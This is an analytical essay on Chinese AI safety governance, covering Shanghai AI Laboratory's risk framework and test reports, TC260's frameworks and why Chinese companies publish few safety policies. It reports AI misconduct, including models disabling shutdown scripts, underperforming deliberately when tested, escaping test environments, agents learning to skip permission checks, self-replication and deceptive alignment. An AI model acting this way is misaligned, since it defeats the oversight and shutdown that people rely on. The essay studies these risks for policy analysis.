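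But Chinese institutions do discuss the subject, both in the Shanghai framework and in the AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out that version 2.0 of the TC260 framework discusses loss of human control and that its acknowledgments name Alibaba and Huawei. A defender of the blanket-prohibition explanation could say that officials make exceptions for bodies they trust and for documents they supervise, but that would be a different hypothesis.

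The selective permission hypothesis is that state-backed bodies can safely discuss loss of control, while private companies take a political risk if they do. It is hard to refute, because anyone who believed it would have expected a state-backed laboratory to publish first. If it is true, Shanghai AI Laboratory's freedom to discuss the subject is little evidence that companies are free to do so.

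One half of the argument concerns who can speak safely. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on how to interpret Chinese experts' public statements, argues that intellectuals have "considerable leeway" to comment on their own fields, as long as they stay within "the fuzzy bounds of acceptable discourse" and the leadership has not settled on a clear opinion. The claim is about scholars, but extending it to Shanghai AI Laboratory is a natural inference because the laboratory is a research institute with official ties.

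The other half is about what a company stands to lose. According to Chang and Hsiao, Sun says that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors would be reluctant to accept a model that looks risky. The concern about regulators fits the political explanation, but the concern about investors fits the commercial one, so Sun's account only partly supports selective permission.

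The risk could arise during registration. Before releasing a model, companies give the local internet authorities accounts for testing it, as Tse told The Cognitive Revolution, and may go through several rounds of feedback and retraining until the officials are satisfied. If a company had published a red line for deception and then reported that its new model had come close to it, the officials who decide whether the model may go on sale could read that report. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested other developers' models, did not face this problem.

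China's campaign against its internet companies in the early 2020s gives founders another reason to be careful about what they say. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks the authorities had summoned him and the Shanghai stock exchange had suspended the listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Ma then stayed out of public view for about three months. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position.

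The episode makes general caution plausible, since any founder could conclude from it that it is dangerous to argue with regulators in public. It doesn't show that a company would get into trouble for publishing tests of its models, because a safety policy is not an attack on regulators, and officials also had financial reasons to worry about Ant's lending. It would be much better evidence if a former employee described a safety policy that a company had drafted and then withheld on political advice.

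In September 2026, Chinese state media attacked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI for calling for moderation in frontier AI development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, *China Daily* called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and *Global Times* called Anthropic's a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". A Chinese company that published a policy modelled on Anthropic's that month might have seemed to be taking the American side.

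These attacks came more than a year after the Shanghai framework, so they can't explain why the companies were silent before then. They also targeted an American proposal to slow down, and Chinese officials kept discussing AI risks. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Perhaps a Chinese company could safely discuss the dangers of American models well before it could discuss the dangers of its own.

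### No need for a policy

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that binding rules and standards drive AI safety in China, so companies are less likely to publish evaluations of risks that the rules leave out. This explanation depends on neither fear nor a decision to keep quiet. The main national standard covers 31 risks, including forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable answers. On one set of questions, at least 96 per cent of a model's answers must be acceptable to the authorities. Tse says the burden of complying reduces "the appetite for taking on additional safety measures". He adds that Chinese developers use standard techniques such as filtering training data and monitoring for misuse, but mainly against those 31 risks. He is well placed to know, because Concordia AI helps some leading companies develop safety frameworks, though this work may also incline him to describe the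 companies kindly.

Chinese industry insiders take a similar view in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). They say that their companies reduce risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them by Western standards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, however, described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". Kodama argues in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that a state able to make companies test for 31 risks could also make them write safety policies. That is probably right, but companies that wait for instructions will not publish safety policies until the state requires them.

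Companies may also have few employees who work on loss of control, or may prefer to keep a low profile on everything. Little direct evidence supports either possibility, and a general habit of secrecy is hard to reconcile with companies giving away their models and publishing technical papers about them. Such risks have also become harder to dismiss as remote. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. This explanation overlaps with commercial choice because compliance costs money. The two differ in whether anyone in the company seriously considered a safety policy and rejected it.

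### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments above, not forecasts that any of these analysts has made.

| Explanation | Who publishes | When | In which language | On which risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial choice | Companies that sell or raise money abroad | When a customer, investor or foreign law demands it, or after a rival publishes | The language of those customers or investors, often English | Whatever they ask about, which may include loss of control |
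| Blanket prohibition | No developer, state-backed or private | Never, unless the rule changes | Neither Chinese nor English | Other risks, but not loss of control |
| Selective permission | State-backed bodies first, then companies that have an official partner | Soon after a clear signal from the leadership | Either, but in official vocabulary | Risks that official texts already name, with a company's own bad results last |
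| No perceived need | Most companies at about the same time | When a new Chinese standard takes effect | Chinese, for the regulator | The risks in the standard, so loss of control only after regulators add it |

Language is the weakest of these tests. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese AI researchers usually publish in English because the leading international conferences carry more prestige than Chinese journals. Most papers have no full Chinese version, though a blog post may summarise them. Publishing a technical paper in English is therefore weak evidence that researchers were avoiding attention at home.

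Comparing English and Chinese versions of the same company's policy would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four risks that need special attention. A Chinese company that sells in Europe might write a policy in English to satisfy that code. If its Chinese version left out only loss of control, the effort of writing a policy would be a poor explanation for the omission, because the company would already have done the work. If both versions were the same, the political explanations would look weaker.

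The timing of new policies can also help distinguish between explanations, but only if few other things happen at once. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. If selective permission explains the silence, companies should become more willing to publish after such a signal, even without a new legal duty. However, companies also use the conference to compete for attention, and one company's policy could push its rivals to publish theirs. Several policies in the autumn of 2026 could therefore result from either permission or competition.

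The most informative event would be a private company publishing, by itself and in Chinese, a finding that its model had come close to a threshold for loss of control. If regulators then approved the company's next model as usual, it would be hard to argue that such openness is dangerous. If they delayed it without giving a technical reason, the selective permission explanation would look much stronger.

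### Three disputed points

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the Shanghai framework is the kind of document that the companies have failed to publish. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kodama calls it "a detailed FSP" (frontier safety policy), but he doesn't count Shanghai AI Laboratory as a frontier laboratory. His paper with Zhang and colleagues describes the framework as a model for other developers to adopt. Advice to others is less risky to publish than a promise about one's own products, because no product launch depends on it. If the framework is mainly advice, its publication does not show that a company could safely make such a promise, and the argument that the companies' silence is a commercial choice loses its first premise.

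Whether companies are permitted to discuss the subject is also disputed. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the TC260 framework is meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, which makes it hard to dismiss as diplomacy. But they stress that it is not binding, and that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. Although the state discusses loss of control in official texts, that alone does not show that a private company may announce that its own model is becoming hard to control.

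Finally, observers disagree about whether the companies are silent at all. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the first seventeen to sign the voluntary commitments that CAICT promotes. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) treats such pledges as a sign of convergence. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses the same pledge as its example of "imagined convergence" and cautions that *anquan*, in the Chinese term for AI safety (*rengong zhineng anquan*), can mean either "safety" or "security". A company that signs a pledge about *anquan* may mean preventing data leaks or forbidden content. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments in July 2025.

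Some companies have gone further than pledges. Three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. In a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek admitted that further training could weaken an open-weight model's protections. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. People at Z.AI have since helped write the companion framework for open-weight models. Evaluations and research papers do not end a company's silence in the narrow sense, but they show that some Chinese companies do discuss severe risks.

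## Does the framework commit anyone to anything?

A company safety policy needs both a method of testing and a promise to act on the results for the company's own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a method and published results in July 2025 and February 2026, all on other developers' models, but there is much less evidence of a promise. A research institute that tests other developers' models may not take on the obligation that a company does when it publishes a safety policy.

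### The first tests, July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab posted its first technical report, at 97 pages, on 22 July 2025 and revised it four days later. The report covers eighteen models, all available by 10 July. Thirteen are open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five are proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory included large and small models, older and newer ones, and both ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It wanted to see whether risk grew with size or reasoning ability.

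Before testing for risks, Shanghai AI Lab measured the models' general capabilities. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 50.3, while the smallest Llama model from Meta scored 4.9. These scores help in interpreting the risk tests, because a model that can't finish an ordinary multi-step task is unlikely to carry out a cyber attack by itself, even if it doesn't refuse. The laboratory used Inspect AI, a free testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, for some of this work.

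The laboratory assigns models to zones by working back from a red line to a concrete scenario that could contribute to crossing it. This scenario serves as the yellow line. The laboratory then tests whether a model has the ability or tendency that the scenario depends on. A model that lacks it goes into the green zone, and a model that has it goes into the yellow zone if the unacceptable outcome still looks out of reach. The July 2025 results were as follows.

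| Area | Result for the eighteen models, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |
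| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Collusion | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. Collusion has no zone because the laboratory treats it as a systemic risk, which it thinks nobody can judge from a model's capability alone.

The experiment on uncontrolled AI research looked for models that appear to pursue the goal their developers set while secretly pursuing another. A clean result means that the laboratory caught no model doing this, though a model that was very good at hiding its goal might also have passed. It does not mean that models were too weak at AI research to be dangerous, as the experiment's name might suggest. In version 1.5, Shanghai AI Lab renamed the experiment more clearly as "Deceptive Alignment Evaluation".

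The biological and chemical result is inconclusive for a different reason. The laboratory acknowledged that it hadn't studied in enough depth who might try to make a weapon, what they already knew and where they would get stuck. Without that, it couldn't say whether the models' knowledge and skills would bring someone closer to one. Reporting the result as inconclusive seems fair, but it leaves a developer unsure which zone's rules to follow.

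The laboratory also noticed that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The zones alone don't show this decline, because a model can be in the green zone for cyber offence and still score worse than its predecessor.

The persuasion results are the most useful for judging whether the framework binds anyone. Most of the eighteen models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, where the framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If these rules had bound the developers, most of them would have had to act on models already on the market. None of the sources cited here reports that any developer did. Developers of the open-weight models could no longer control deployment, because the weights were already public.

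### One test from set-up to zone

Self-replication is a good test to examine in detail because its goal is concrete. The tester puts an AI agent in a computing environment and checks whether it can set up a working copy of itself on another machine.

Shanghai AI Lab defines successful self-replication as producing a "complete, functional replica", so an agent that copies its parameters but can't start them has failed. To succeed, it has to find its way around an unfamiliar system, install software, and notice and fix errors. These are ordinary system administration tasks, and companies want coding agents that are good at them. A developer would therefore find it hard to remove the ability to self-replicate without making its product worse.

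Capability and propensity need separate scores. The natural measures are how often the agent succeeds when told to copy itself and how often it tries unprompted. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts on instruction and never tries unprompted. Someone with bad intentions could use it to start an unsupervised copy, so the scenario behind the yellow line is realistic. But people could still find the copy and shut it down, and the agent shows no sign of resisting, so the red line is some way off. By the framework's logic, this agent belongs in the yellow zone.

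The laboratory reported that most models were in the green zone for self-replication and that "certain reasoning models" were in the yellow zone. These zones roughly match the models' general abilities. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 50.3 on GAIA, while its ordinary model of the same size scored 20.0. But QwQ-32b, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored only 8.5. Reasoning alone evidently does not make a model a capable agent, which may be why only some of the reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

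The same score also means more for an open-weight model than for a proprietary one. The laboratory didn't have the parameters of Claude or GPT-4o, so it presumably used a stand-in for them when it tested whether those models could copy themselves. Such a test can show that Claude has the necessary skill, but not whether it could get at its real parameters, which depends on the security of Anthropic's servers. An open-weight model's parameters are on the tester's own disk, as they would be for anyone else who runs it.

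### Version 1.5, February 2026

Shanghai AI Lab's second report, dated 15 February 2026, tests thirteen models chosen from those available by 31 January. Eight are from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.AI. Five, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are from American companies. The report does not cover DeepSeek's models, but the first report did. By February 2026 the laboratory had therefore published risk tests on at least one model from each of China's seven main commercial developers, including some that had published no safety policy.

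The second report updates five of the seven areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It has no new experiments on collusion or on biological and chemical risks. The lack of new biological and chemical experiments is unfortunate, because the laboratory was least certain about those risks in 2025.

The laboratory added seventeen scenarios to PACEbench, its test of cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. PACEbench now has 32 environments. The laboratory also gave agents shorter hacking exercises with a hidden target. Models with better general reasoning did better on these exercises. They solved easy and medium ones quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of unfamiliar programs. Agents also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at working out what had gone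 wrong.

This weakness is probably the finding that will become outdated soonest. The laboratory cites a METR estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete with 50 per cent reliability doubles about every seven months. Even at that pace, task length would have more than doubled between January and November 2026.

The laboratory tested how well ten newly released models could change the opinions of other models. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. The laboratory then tried a form of training that reduced shifts of opinion by 62.36 per cent at best, without making the models less capable in general. The training seems to make models harder to persuade, which is useful when AI agents negotiate with one another but does little for a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

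The deception experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model given further training on data with a small share of bad examples becomes dishonest about subjects those examples did not cover. The laboratory found that 1 to 5 per cent bad data was enough to cause this. A company could easily include that much by accident, for instance by training a model on unchecked user feedback. Removing more of the bad examples helped, but the laboratory called the improvement in honesty "marginal".

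For uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory studied agents that change as they work by remembering what succeeded and building their own tools. It calls the harmful kind of change "misevolution". For example, an agent might learn that skipping a permission check lets it finish tasks sooner, and then keep skipping it. A safety test at release would miss this because the agent would not yet have learned the habit. The laboratory found that adding safety reminders to the agents' instructions gave only superficial protection.

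The laboratory got more reassuring results on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It followed agents running on software called OpenClaw as they read and reacted to other agents' posts, and concluded that this "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". That conclusion is tentative and covers only one website, so it provides little evidence about agents that meet in other settings.

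In the new self-replication test, agents had limited computing resources and faced a persistent threat of termination, and the laboratory looked for survival-driven behaviour. This is closer than the original test to the loss of control that people worry about, because it examines what might make an agent copy itself unprompted.

The laboratory also tried a safeguard in which, over repeated rounds, an attacking AI looks for weaknesses in a computer system and a defending AI repairs them. The defender got better at repairs. This makes the systems that a criminal might attack safer, but it doesn't make the model that the criminal uses any less dangerous.

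Overall, the safeguards worked better against outside attackers and persuasive models than against bad behavior that an agent develops on its own. In February 2026, the laboratory therefore had better tests for loss of control than remedies for it, as its researchers openly acknowledged.

Version 1.5 is also less closely tied to the framework's rules than the first report was. The 2025 summary table had a column for risk zones. The corresponding table in version 1.5 describes the experiments, but neither it nor the abstract gives any zones. A developer that read the summary would learn that its model had weaknesses but not what it should do about them under the framework.

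Neither report describes the risks of current models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In May, the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. These indices are separate from the framework's red and yellow lines, so they do not show that any model has entered the red zone. Still, the laboratory's finding that no model crossed a red line dates from July 2025, and anyone citing it should give that date.

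### Whom the framework binds

In the red zone, the framework requires the developer to suspend development, deployment or both. This requirement is strict, but it binds only developers that have adopted the framework. It therefore matters whether Shanghai AI Laboratory has adopted its own framework.

The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, presents the work as a way "to guide safer deployment" and to help teams assess risks consistently. It lists periodic re-evaluation among its "recommendations" but doesn't state that the laboratory will apply the framework to the models it releases. Tse and colleagues likewise address their companion framework to AI developers in general and mostly "recommend" measures. None of the sources cited here quotes a passage from version 1.0 or 2.0 in which the laboratory promises anything about its own models. On this evidence the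 framework is guidance, although a pledge in the full text of either version would change that.

The laboratory could show a commitment through its conduct even if the text contained none. But none of its own models, such as InternLM and SafeWork-R1, is among the eighteen models in the first report or the thirteen in the second.

There are innocent explanations for InternLM's absence. Readers would have reason to doubt a ranking in which the laboratory evaluated its own model, and InternLM may not have seemed advanced enough to matter. But the second explanation doesn't fit the first report well, because the laboratory included Llama and Qwen models with only seven or eight billion parameters to compare sizes. The first is a good reason to leave InternLM out of a public comparison but not to release it without testing, and the laboratory may well have tested it privately.

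No source cited here shows the laboratory testing one of its own models against the framework before release, publishing such a result, or delaying a release because of one. This is fairly weak evidence about delays, since developers often postpone releases without saying why. It is stronger evidence about test results, because the laboratory has been quick to publish results for other developers' models.

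The clearest example of a staged release comes from a company, Z.AI. In August 2026 it cited the risk of misuse and let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first. It then gave wider access through its online service and published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, use this to show that developers of open-weight models don't have to release everything at once. They don't credit the Shanghai framework with the decision.

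Zhou Bowen's university page claims that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report, but it names none. "Adopted" could mean anything from using one of the tests to following the rules about zones. The easiest adoption to verify is in the companion framework, which uses the red and yellow lines from version 2.0, and Concordia AI helped write both documents.

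Publication itself arguably creates some commitment now, because the laboratory has said which outcomes it considers unacceptable and would be embarrassed if InternLM produced one. But that depends on outsiders finding out, and they can't compare InternLM with the yellow lines if nobody publishes its results. The laboratory's guidelines could also gain force later, since Zhou helps to lead a ministry committee on AI standards, and standards can become conditions for doing business.

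As publications, the two technical reports most resemble the work of an independent evaluator such as METR. An evaluator names the models, describes the tests and publishes the results, leaving any action to the developers. This work is useful, and few organisations do it on this scale. But if the laboratory had found a red-zone result for GPT-5.2 or Kimi K2, it would have had no power to suspend anything.

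### How company policies compare

The best available benchmark for such documents is METR's December 2025 survey of twelve company safety policies, which counted how many of the policies had each of nine common elements. The table compares the most relevant elements with the Shanghai framework and with what the laboratory has done.

| Element | Company policies, December 2025 | Shanghai framework and laboratory |
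|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Red and yellow lines |
| Schedule for evaluations | 9 of 12 | Periodic re-evaluation recommended, with no interval on the project page |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Yes, in the red zone, but for developers in general |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Also in the red zone, as an alternative or an addition |
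| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Recommends risk committees, review boards and clear responsibilities |
| Outside review | Part of accountability in METR's count | Tse and colleagues recommend it for the most capable open-weight models |
| Applies to the author's own models | Yes | No evidence found |

On paper, the framework has most of what METR looked for. It is more complete than some company policies, since three of the twelve had no capability thresholds and four had no conditions for halting development. Someone who compared only the headings would conclude that Shanghai AI Laboratory had written a frontier safety policy.

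Under the Shanghai framework, whichever developer decides to use it has to act, whereas OpenAI and Meta make promises about their own conduct. In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI writes that "we" do not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are small enough, and Meta writes that "we will stop development" if it can't reduce a critical risk. A reader therefore knows which company has to keep each promise and can complain if it doesn't.

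The excerpt from xAI's policy is less firmly worded. It refers to thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits xAI to very little. METR also counts intentions without checking whether the companies carry them out. For instance, it gives all twelve policies credit for accountability because they express an intention to have some internal or external oversight.

Some companies assign this oversight to a specific person or group. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes an officer at Anthropic responsible for ensuring that the company designs and implements its policy effectively. OpenAI has an internal group that reviews test reports but can only recommend safeguards to the leadership, and Google DeepMind has a council that periodically reviews how the company implements its framework. Outsiders therefore know whom to ask at these three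 companies, though at least one company in the comparison had appointed no internal body. Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework recommends similar committees to developers, but the sources cited here name no person or committee at the laboratory with the power to stop a release.

Both sides have least to show on outside review. In the companion framework, Tse and colleagues call for third-party audits of open-weight models that exceed the best proprietary ones, and full access for auditors before release. These demands would fall on companies such as Z.AI. The laboratory provides outside review for other developers, in a sense, but there is no sign in these sources that anyone reviews it.

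The evaluation schedule is also vaguer than in most company policies. METR looked for a concrete timeline for when and how often a developer has to test. The laboratory's two reports came out seven months apart, which is a respectable pace for such large studies, but many companies would have released a new model in the meantime. A developer that tested at the same interval could sell a model for months before anyone tested it. The recommendation to test before release avoids this problem, provided that the developer does the testing.

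Eleven of the twelve policies have measures to protect a model's parameters from theft. A self-replication test can't assess this protection from outside, and the protection is of no use for a model whose parameters the developer publishes. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to any framework that has to work for Chinese companies, most of whose leading models are open-weight.

The Shanghai framework covers loss of control more fully than many of the companies' policies do. According to METR's list of the dangers each policy addresses, Meta's covers only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42's covers biological threats and cyber attacks. Cohere's and Nvidia's also omit loss of control. Naver's and xAI's include it, Google DeepMind's covers misalignment, and several others cover the related danger of AI research by AI systems. If a Chinese company had published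 a translation of Meta's policy in 2025, it would still have said nothing about loss of control. The Shanghai framework discusses much more than Meta's policy does, though it commits the laboratory to less.

### The weakness of company promises

This comparison arguably flatters the companies. Their policies were voluntary when they wrote them, and a promise that a company can withdraw is not much stronger than advice. The best example is Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development includes the older version of Anthropic's policy, so it may already be too high.

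Google DeepMind had already weakened a commitment in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework, both from that year. In version 2.0 the company said it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, after further testing and changes to its picture of the threats. Version 3.0 left more of this to the company's discretion, and its score fell. The same study gave the companies a median score of only 6 per cent for their measures against loss of control, the lowest in its assessment of how they treat risks. The Western policies therefore set a very low standard on loss of control, the subject where the Shanghai framework is supposed to be remarkable.

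The reply is right about the quality of the promises, but it would be wrong to treat them as equivalent to guidelines. People noticed Anthropic's change because the old commitment was in writing and named the company that had made it. Critics could quote it, and Anthropic had to give reasons. Shanghai AI Laboratory could release a model that falls in its own yellow zone without breaking any promise recorded in these sources.

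The policies are also no longer entirely voluntary. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company still decides much of what its framework contains and can revise it, so the law would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. But while a commitment stands, the company has a legal duty to keep it. No comparable legal duty applies to the laboratory's guidelines.

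The laboratory could close most of this gap without rewriting the framework. It would have to test the next InternLM model before release, publish the zone for each risk and say who approved the decision. It already has the tests and has published similar results for models from all seven of the Chinese companies.

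## What Chinese authorities allow to be said about loss of control

Several behaviours that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for, such as deception and self-replication, also appear in Chinese government documents. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published an edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework discusses AI escaping human control. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which companies must satisfy before they can offer a chatbot to the public, supervised all three editions.

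Chinese authorities therefore allow discussion of loss of control. It is less clear whether they allow a company to say about its own models what officials say about AI in general, or whether they allow anyone to conclude that China should slow down.

### The TC260 framework, 2024 to 2026

Chinese diplomats had raised loss of control before the framework's first edition. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection compiled by MIRI, an American advocacy group. MIRI chose statements that show a willingness to cooperate, so although the collection reliably documents what people said, it is poor evidence of how common such views are.

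TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. According to its introduction, the framework is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. As The Straits Times paraphrased it, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

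Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places this scenario among the "derivative" risks, alongside job losses and data centres' electricity use. It was striking for a standards committee to publish the scenario, but the committee's wording committed it to very little, since almost nothing about the distant future can be ruled out.

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and sought power. It also added a general principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer found practical measures in this version as well. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the committee suggests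 circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system immediately.

The experts who explained version 2.0 to Chinese readers used blunter language than the document itself. One interpretation on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought "existential risks" into policy. Companies' lawyers could have found both phrases in 2025 in commentary on an official document.

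TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The drafters included a research institute and a technical centre of the cyberspace administration, along with other institutes and companies, according to The Beijing News' notice of the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, they write that AI already shows 自我递归提升的自加速态势, "a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement". They ask whether the technology's speed and direction will 超出人类的预判和掌控, "exceed what humans can foresee and control", and call for vigilance.

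A state committee has publicly gone further on loss of control than the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The project page for the laboratory's framework uses only the narrower phrase "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D".

In the main text of version 3.0, TC260 warns more specifically that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after an order to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Some also broke out of a closed test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. This last example closely resembles the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but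 the committee names no company.

In two years, TC260 moved from describing a scenario it could not rule out to citing behaviour that developers had reported. This makes loss of control easier for companies to discuss, because they no longer have to speculate about self-aware machines. A company could say that it tests for shutdown resistance and cite version 3.0 as the reason.

The committee calls developing AI through innovation 第一要务, "the first priority", while describing risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance. In the same paragraph it calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks, and in the first principle it promises timely action against dangers to human survival. None of this implies slower AI development. Although Version 3.0 is largely technical, the committee also takes a side in the dispute with the United States by criticizing "certain countries"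 for using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software.

### Xi Jinping's speech and the agent guidelines

Two months before version 3.0, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should remain under human control. In the same speech of 17 July, as quoted by MIRI, he said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

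The fifth principle of version 3.0 lists the same four measures in the same order and ends with almost the same words as Xi's sentence, 人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("AI is always under human control"). The principle was evidently adapted to match the speech. For a Chinese company, this match matters more than the technical detail, because quoting the country's leader on the need to control AI carries very little political risk.

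By then officials had applied the idea to AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they carry out tasks by themselves. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, and give the user final authority over an agent's decisions.

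"Operational loss of control" seems to mean a much smaller problem than AI competing with humanity for power. An agent that cancels the wrong hotel bookings and ignores the command to stop would probably qualify. But a developer needs some of the same tools for both problems, such as records of what the agent did and a way to interrupt it. The guidelines therefore give companies an ordinary commercial reason to write about controlling agents, and they can do so without mentioning human extinction.

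Officials may also be comfortable with the subject partly because "control" has a political meaning. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, put threats to the regime first in his September 2026 list of six AI risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian retelling of a *Newsweek* article. He worried about hostile forces using foreign models to spread harmful messages. Warnings about uncontrolled AI support the case for more state supervision, so the authorities have little reason to suppress them in general.

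### Guidance and law

Most of these texts are not law. Mark (2024), a law firm partner, described version 1.0 as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, and Sheehan and Singer took the same view of version 2.0. The presenter of the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (CCTV News, 2026) introduced version 3.0 as guidance and "not a mandatory law". The table separates these texts from the rules companies must follow.

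| Text | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Guidance | A future AI that competes with people for control |
| TC260 framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | Preventing loss of control as a principle, with emergency stops |
| Agent guidelines | May 2026 | Government guidelines; The Straits Times mentions no penalties | "Operational loss of control" of agents |
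| Xi's speech | July 2026 | Political direction | Keeping AI under human control |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Self-accelerating improvement and models that evade control |
| Registration rules and the standard listing 31 risks | In force by September 2025 | Companies must comply to offer a chatbot to the public | Mainly forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable answers |

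The difference between guidance and law is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators could use version 3.0 as a 标尺, a measuring stick, when they supervise companies. He also said companies that voluntarily followed it would earn more trust from users.

His first point could discourage disclosure, because a company that publishes a test in which its model resisted shutdown gives the regulator a result to judge the company by. His second comes close to inviting companies, on state television, to show that they take the guidance seriously. A cautious company could satisfy both by describing its safeguards in public and keeping its bad results private.

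Guidance can also become binding quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which would be an obvious basis for a mandatory standard on agent safety. Such a standard wouldn't necessarily oblige companies to publish anything, since a regulator can collect test reports in private.

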